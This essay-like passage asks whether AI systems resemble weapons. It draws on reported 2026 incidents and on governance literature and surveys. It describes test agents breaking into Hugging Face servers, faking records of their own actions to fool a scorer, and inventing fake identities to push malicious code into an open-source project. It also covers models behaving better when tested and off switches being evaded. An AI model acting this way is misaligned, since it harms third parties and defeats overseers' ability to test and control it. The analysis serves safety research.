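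Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. They spent the following days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, partly by faking the records of their own actions. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about the scorer. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

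The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its count, 97 were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were trying to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 were trying to help other agents (an agent could have several motives). The scorer was the main reason for about 60. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. I don't think this difference matters much for the comparison with weapons, since in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

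A more important disagreement is about what the agents understood. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what their task allowed. One acknowledged this, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

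Some of the agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to cooperate in training where several agents work together on one task, and that this generalised to agents with different tasks. The research model's training had also rewarded some successful cheating, as in the reward-hacking experiments, and this kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

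### Real companies in an imaginary exercise

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were affected.

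Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" after its Claude models breached three companies during cyber tests, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Of all the incidents in 2026, this one is the most like an accident with a weapon. If an army used the wrong map to mark out a firing range and shelled a village, it would need a better map, because the guns would have worked just as they do on wooden targets.

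A gun fired at a village because of a wrong map cannot notice the village. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that three Claude models each behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. A model that stops when it sees such evidence provides a safeguard that no gun has. But a model that explains the evidence away, or decides that the task matters more, will do harm, and giving it correct information about its targets might not prevent that harm next time. The three models worked on different exercises, so their different reactions don't show which model is safest.

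How to classify an incident can also depend on what the system had to do to get in. An agent might open files on a government website that were left public by mistake. Search engines' crawlers do this too, and people don't take it as a sign that a crawler was trying to get those files in particular. An agent that was refused access and then looked for another way in would be much more like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

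### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident while testing AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these counts can't be compared without knowing how many runs each model had.

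Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog (2026).

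AISI listed five factors that may have contributed. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that safeguards were disabled, that the agents were deliberately given internet access, and that nobody had told them what they were prohibited from doing online. The lack of a clear rule makes the result less alarming, since one might have prevented some of the 19 actions. But it only explains why nothing discouraged the agents from inventing people. They invented them to get past a maintainer who could say no.

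Even when two models have the same number of runs, a count of completed attacks mixes propensity with capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model completes an attack nobody asked for in 30 per cent of runs and another does so in 6 per cent. The first model may be five times as inclined to attack, or both may start an attack in 30 per cent of runs, with the first always finishing and the second finishing one time in five. Developers need to know which explanation is right, because if the second model is merely less competent, a more capable successor with the same inclinations will do more damage.

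### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Did a person intend the harm? | Did a component or configuration fail? | Did the system choose harmful steps nobody asked for because they served an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | No | Yes, the agent could change live data | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes, isolation failed and OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning was not running | Yes, to get a passing score |
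| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | No | Yes, the tests were open to the internet by mistake | Partly, since breaking in was the task but the targets should have been fictional |
| AISI's test, July 2026 | No | Not by accident, since AISI chose the permissive conditions | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs |

The last column involves the most judgement. At Replit the harmful step achieved nothing for the agent, so a mistake is the simplest explanation. At Hugging Face hundreds of agents took many different steps over several days, and it is hard to see what connects those steps except the goal of passing the test. That kind of connection is the unity condition, which was used earlier to distinguish a hungry animal from a thermostat.

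### Were these ordinary configuration failures?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. When the company later ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, possibly by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring after learning what to look for.

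People also missed warnings, as they did in the nuclear forces that Sagan studied. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the agents, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. A nuclear safety engineer would recognize many of the remedies OpenAI has announced, such as overlapping controls that fail independently and clear rules about who can halt a run. On this reading, older technologies are still a good model for the risks of AI, and OpenAI simply hadn't learned the lessons they offer.

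The configuration explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they went there. They were looking for a way to raise their score, which a misconfigured bomb would not have done. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the agents' first message board, and closed the routes they knew about. By 8 July, agents had a new board and were back on the internet by other means, whereas the last switch was enough to stop the Goldsboro bomb from detonating. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned then to look for one, which is also something that doesn't happen to bombs.

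The agents' mistake about the scorer is even better evidence. They already had answers that would have passed, and no fact about the network or the permissions explains why they kept going for days. Predicting this would have required knowing that they wanted a passing score and falsely believed that the scorer would check their methods. Dennett calls this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance, and here it works better than a complete technical description of the system.

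Even the hundredfold improvement fits the weapons comparison less well than it first appears, because part of what OpenAI changed was a set of written instructions. Instructions can change what an agent tries to do, as well as what it is able to do, whereas a bomb can't respond to instructions.

I therefore think the configuration reading is right about Replit, mostly right about Anthropic's three incidents and inadequate for Hugging Face. This doesn't show that the agents had the "will to survive" Harari describes. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and one coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Any drive they had to keep running was weaker than their interest in the shared project. There is also no evidence that their aim would have lasted beyond the test.

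### The limits of incident reports

Incidents become known because something went wrong, so reports of them rarely show how often things go right. Anthropic and AISI gave both the number of incidents and the total number of runs, which work out to one run in 23,500 and one run in 12. Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of tests, so the gap of nearly 2,000 times must be due in large part to the test conditions, and neither figure is a guide to how often an agent will misbehave in an office. Nearly all these agents were also working on cybersecurity tasks, which call for breaking into systems.

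The Hugging Face numbers are hard to use for a different reason, because the agents did not act independently. Over 90 per cent of those already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in, because they were reading each other's messages. Statistically, 700 agents joining one attack is closer to one event than to 700. The 700 were a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but the figure might have been zero if the first few had not found the board.

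Companies also have to look for incidents before they can report them. Anthropic searched its records only after its competitor's disclosure, and most of its victims didn't know they had been affected. Lowenstein Sandler correctly points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but a company that never searches will have nothing to disclose. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators thought the incidents might be a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This seems unlikely for OpenAI, which had to admit to missing warnings for weeks and then delayed its own research.

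Outside investigators help, but OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They write that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while negotiating the text, they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

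The agents' motives are the least certain of the findings. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained output that agents had faked, though only in small trials. It is fairly safe to conclude that the agents wanted to fool the scorer, because that aim appears in their messages and actions as well as their reasoning. The evidence that they seldom tried to deceive humans is weaker, since it comes from a search that found little.

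According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers study what motives drove the worst ones and how training produced those motives. For the Hugging Face attack, a useful experiment would be to tell the same model that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether it still attacks anyone. Wijk and colleagues could not try this because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model after the incident.

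## Policy studies and surveys on how the comparison is used

Governments have to make rules for AI before researchers have settled what drove the agents at Hugging Face, and many of the proposals they receive borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and kept those that explicitly use the nuclear case to discuss AI's risks or governance. She left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations. These criteria suit a collection of lessons, but they exclude many people who think the comparison teaches nothing, so the 43 works can't show how widely scholars accept it.

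Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One is the early years of nuclear technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI developer's rivals would stay close behind even if its security were as good as at Los Alamos, so a developer that puts off safety work until just before building a powerful system will have little time to do it. Another area is rivalry between states, and a third is international institutions, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The fourth, which is fairly new, is domestic safety regulation of the kind governments apply to nuclear power stations.

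Hatz argues that scholars use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for several purposes that don't require the two to be closely alike. This answers critics' frequent objection that the technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. The comparison gives scholars concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It also provides warnings, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put an international body in control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one of the works, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The comparison also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since people in power seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb in the 1940s.

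A comparison can make radical proposals discussable even if the two cases have very little in common, but it needs more similarity than Hatz suggests to serve as a warning. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to expect a similar AI plan to fail only if today's governments would also reject a plan that locked in the leader's advantage. They probably would, but that is a similarity between governments, and it doesn't depend on how alike the two technologies are.

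### A difference missing from the list

Hatz also collects the differences that scholars mention most. AI is software, it develops unusually fast, private companies lead the work, and inspectors would find it hard to verify an agreement. Governments also don't agree about the dangers as they did after Hiroshima. The list does not include the possibility that AI has goals of its own. Individual works may well discuss it, but it is evidently not one of the main objections policy scholars raise.

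For many of the scholars' questions, it doesn't matter that the comparison leaves out goals. Whether Washington trusts Beijing to keep a treaty depends mostly on the two governments, and a bomb's lack of goals never made that trust easier. But the omission matters for verification. Scholars worry that a government or company will hide what its software can do. Nuclear inspectors have the same worry about the people who run an enrichment plant, but the uranium doesn't change when they inspect it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. So even if an honest company gave inspectors complete access to a model, they could still misjudge how it behaves.

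### Chips in place of uranium

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments track both. Supporters of *compute governance* want to treat advanced computer chips similarly, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of them and very few companies can make them. Hatz notes that these supporters concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

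In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University say they think these limits make the nuclear comparison unsuitable for AI governance, for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. No group of countries can reliably withhold any of its inputs from everyone else, as the smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China shows. And AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position.

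The objection about withholding is the strongest of the three. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the material elsewhere, and cheaper training methods or freely available models reduce what the cartel controls. But Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors. A delay may be very useful to a government that needs a few years to prepare its hospitals and power grid, even if it would be a poor result for a treaty meant to last decades. Horowitz and Kahn also say that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might one day bring a sudden advantage like the bomb's, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

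None of their reasons concerns whether AI has goals. They recommend learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which oversee medicines and aircraft. Those technologies have no goals either, so switching to these models doesn't help someone who rejects the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons lack goals. The regulator still expects the product to behave in a test as it will in use.

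Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when it was being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Measurements on ordinary roads had revealed the higher emissions. The cars had no goals of their own. Engineers had written the software to cheat, and investigators could find the instructions and the people responsible. An AI system that learned its behaviour might do the same without anyone intending it, though testing in realistic conditions would help in both cases.

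### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They named it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals will sabotage the project before it gets that far, with cyberattacks or in the extreme with strikes on data centres. In their view, if every state expects this, each has less reason to race.

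In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM, a proposal for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects. They call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical", since nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. They also write that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool" and might escape its builder's control, which would alarm even the builder's allies. So a prominent proposal modelled on nuclear strategy rejects the idea that AI is like a bomb. It can consistently do so because its threat is aimed at governments. But sabotage has to come early, because a strike on a data centre would achieve much less once a system had copied itself to other computers. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to advanced AI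 development, points out in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal assumes somebody can notice dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, since the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report, or happen across many laboratories at once. Spies able to monitor a rival's project could also steal from it, which raises tensions further.

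The danger of false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is about to build superintelligence. Intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of real attempts, but would also raise the alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing was happening. The chance of a correct alarm in any year would then be 1.8 per cent and the chance of a false one 4.9 per cent, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. NORAD's officers could check a suspicious screen against radar within minutes, but it isn't clear what comparable check would exist for superintelligence.

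Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They want states to agree on ways to verify each other's projects and to respond to suspicious activity in stages, so that a mistaken first response doesn't have to be a missile strike. They also expect the final approach to superintelligence to take months or years. Their defence is reasonable if states would attack each other's projects even without the proposal. But no state has yet destroyed a rival's data centre to stop an AI project, so the claim that states would sabotage each other by default rests on theory.

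Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, raised a separate problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little extra reason to halt. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, an attempt costs 10, and rivals stop four attempts in five. The attempt is still worth making, because a one-in-five chance of 100 is worth 20. If failure also brought nuclear retaliation that did 1,000 in damage, the same attempt would have an expected loss of 790. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. That would be useful, but much less than nuclear deterrence is supposed to achieve.

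Cold War history can also support nearly opposite advice. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on what stabilised the superpowers' rivalry, but they recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Both sides have a precedent, since the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected the missiles they would need for retaliation. Which precedent applies depends on whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile, and that can't be determined from nuclear history.

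### Nuclear power as a model for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for AI accidents. They leave military AI out of their argument, so it doesn't apply to arms control. The choice makes sense for civilian systems. A power company wants its reactor to produce something useful without hurting anyone, a government inspects the reactor, and the company suffers if the reactor fails. A bomb's owners want it to be destructive, and they keep its faults secret.

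The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review draw mostly on this civilian history. They recommend a single regulator with technical expertise, mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and liability rules that require operators to carry insurance. Some also recommend *affirmative safety*, which requires developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit before going ahead.

To be 95 per cent confident from tests alone that a system's true failure rate is below one task in 10,000, a developer needs roughly 30,000 independent tests without a failure. A system that failed at that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Nuclear engineers need fewer tests because they can test valves and pumps separately and calculate how a reactor made of them will behave. AI developers mostly can't do this, because a model doesn't divide into parts with separate jobs.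 The figure of 30,000 also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

The nuclear power comparison has the same limit. A reactor can behave in ways its operators don't expect, as happened at Three Mile Island, but it won't learn which readings pass inspection, whereas an advanced AI might.

### Which measures need a passive device

Many of the measures these scholars borrow act on people, companies or hardware. Others act on the AI system, and the scholars assume, usually without saying so, that the system won't respond to the measures.

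| Measure | What it acts on | Does it rely on the system staying passive? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Sellers and buyers | No, unless a system can obtain computing power for itself |
| Inspections that count chips | Data centres | No |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Companies | No |
| Two approvals to copy a model's weights | Employees | No for a stored file, but yes if a running agent can reach the approval system |
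| Sabotage of a rival's project | Governments and hardware | Not if it comes early, but increasingly if it comes late |
| Safety tests before release | The model's behaviour | Yes, it must behave in tests as it does in use |
| Coded locks and off switches | The running system | Yes, it must not look for a way round them |

The measures that rely on people and hardware would be just as useful, and arguably more useful, if AI turned out to have goals, because they limit how many such systems exist and who runs them. They can fail in the ordinary ways that Horowitz and Kahn describe, such as through smuggling. Tests, locks and off switches, by contrast, can fail even when everyone involved is honest and competent. They are still worth having, but a developer who relies on them needs evidence about the particular model, which a good safety record with missiles can't provide.

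A proposal for coded locks can easily mix the two kinds. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz reviews, studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with rivals and considered what this implies for "Permissive Action Links for AI". He found that sharing the more complex technologies requires a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. That lesson applies well to AI because it is about governments, but we can't learn from nuclear history whether the lock would hold a capable agent.

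### What AI experts believe

Experts disagree about whether AI systems will remain without goals of their own. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. A respondent could consistently agree with both statements by expecting tools in the next decade and drives much later.

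Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field gives the averages for each profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
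| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives. The groups differed far more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving system. So the professions may disagree more about whether ordinary controls, such as locks and off switches, will still work on advanced AI than about what it will be like.

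These averages may be unreliable, however. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from a fellowship programme that Field attended. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. With so few people, chance could easily explain the half-point gap between them and the academics on whether AIs will be tools, but it is much less likely to explain the gap on turning AIs off. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10 per cent responded, and those who did may have had stronger views about AI safety than those who didn't.

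Field groups experts' beliefs into two clusters and concludes that experts hold two world views, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought AIs would be tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. But because the clusters are groups of beliefs, they don't show that the experts divide into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many respondents probably held some views from each cluster.

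He also found that people who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well were less likely to expect AIs without goals (29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of the rest). He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

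In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, with a question that didn't require choosing between tool and agent. More than four in five of those asked about it thought it likely that, by 2043, some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. A researcher could agree while believing that all the goals will come from users. Even then, a safeguard designed for a device that does nothing on its own would be less reliable for such a system.

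These figures measure what people believe, so they don't show whether the comparison with weapons is sound. Expert opinion would be better evidence if experts had a record of correct predictions about advanced AI, but the systems are too new for anyone to have much of one.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

People compare AI to many things besides weapons. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, catalogued 55 analogies for AI in his 2023 review *AI Is Like…*, including the human brain, the discovery of fire and first contact with aliens. Some describe what AI is and others describe what it might do to society, so two people can choose different analogies without disagreeing. Maas thinks the choice matters because lawmakers and courts often decide which existing rules apply to a new technology by asking what it resembles.

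The public's comparisons are also changing. In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and her colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and found 20 common types. During that year, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer by the researchers' measures. People's metaphors also helped predict their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The metaphors may not have caused the trust, since good experiences with a chatbot could lead someone both to trust it and to call it a friend.

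Testing whether a comparison changes people's views requires assigning different comparisons at random. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky did this in 2011 with descriptions of crime in an imaginary city. About three quarters of readers proposed catching and punishing criminals when crime was described as a beast, compared with a little over half when it was described as a virus. But Gerard Steen and his colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up. Readers moved towards tougher policing whichever metaphor they saw, even if they saw none. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later defended the effect with new experiments, so it may be real but small, or may depend on what people already think about crime.

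Field's survey included a similar test on AI, in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four texts. These were a text by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which concentrates on the dangers of other technologies; a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; and an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Respondents liked Russell's text best, and concern about AI rose slightly after the readings, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The respondents were also experts who had thought about AI for years, and ministers new to the subject might be easier to sway.
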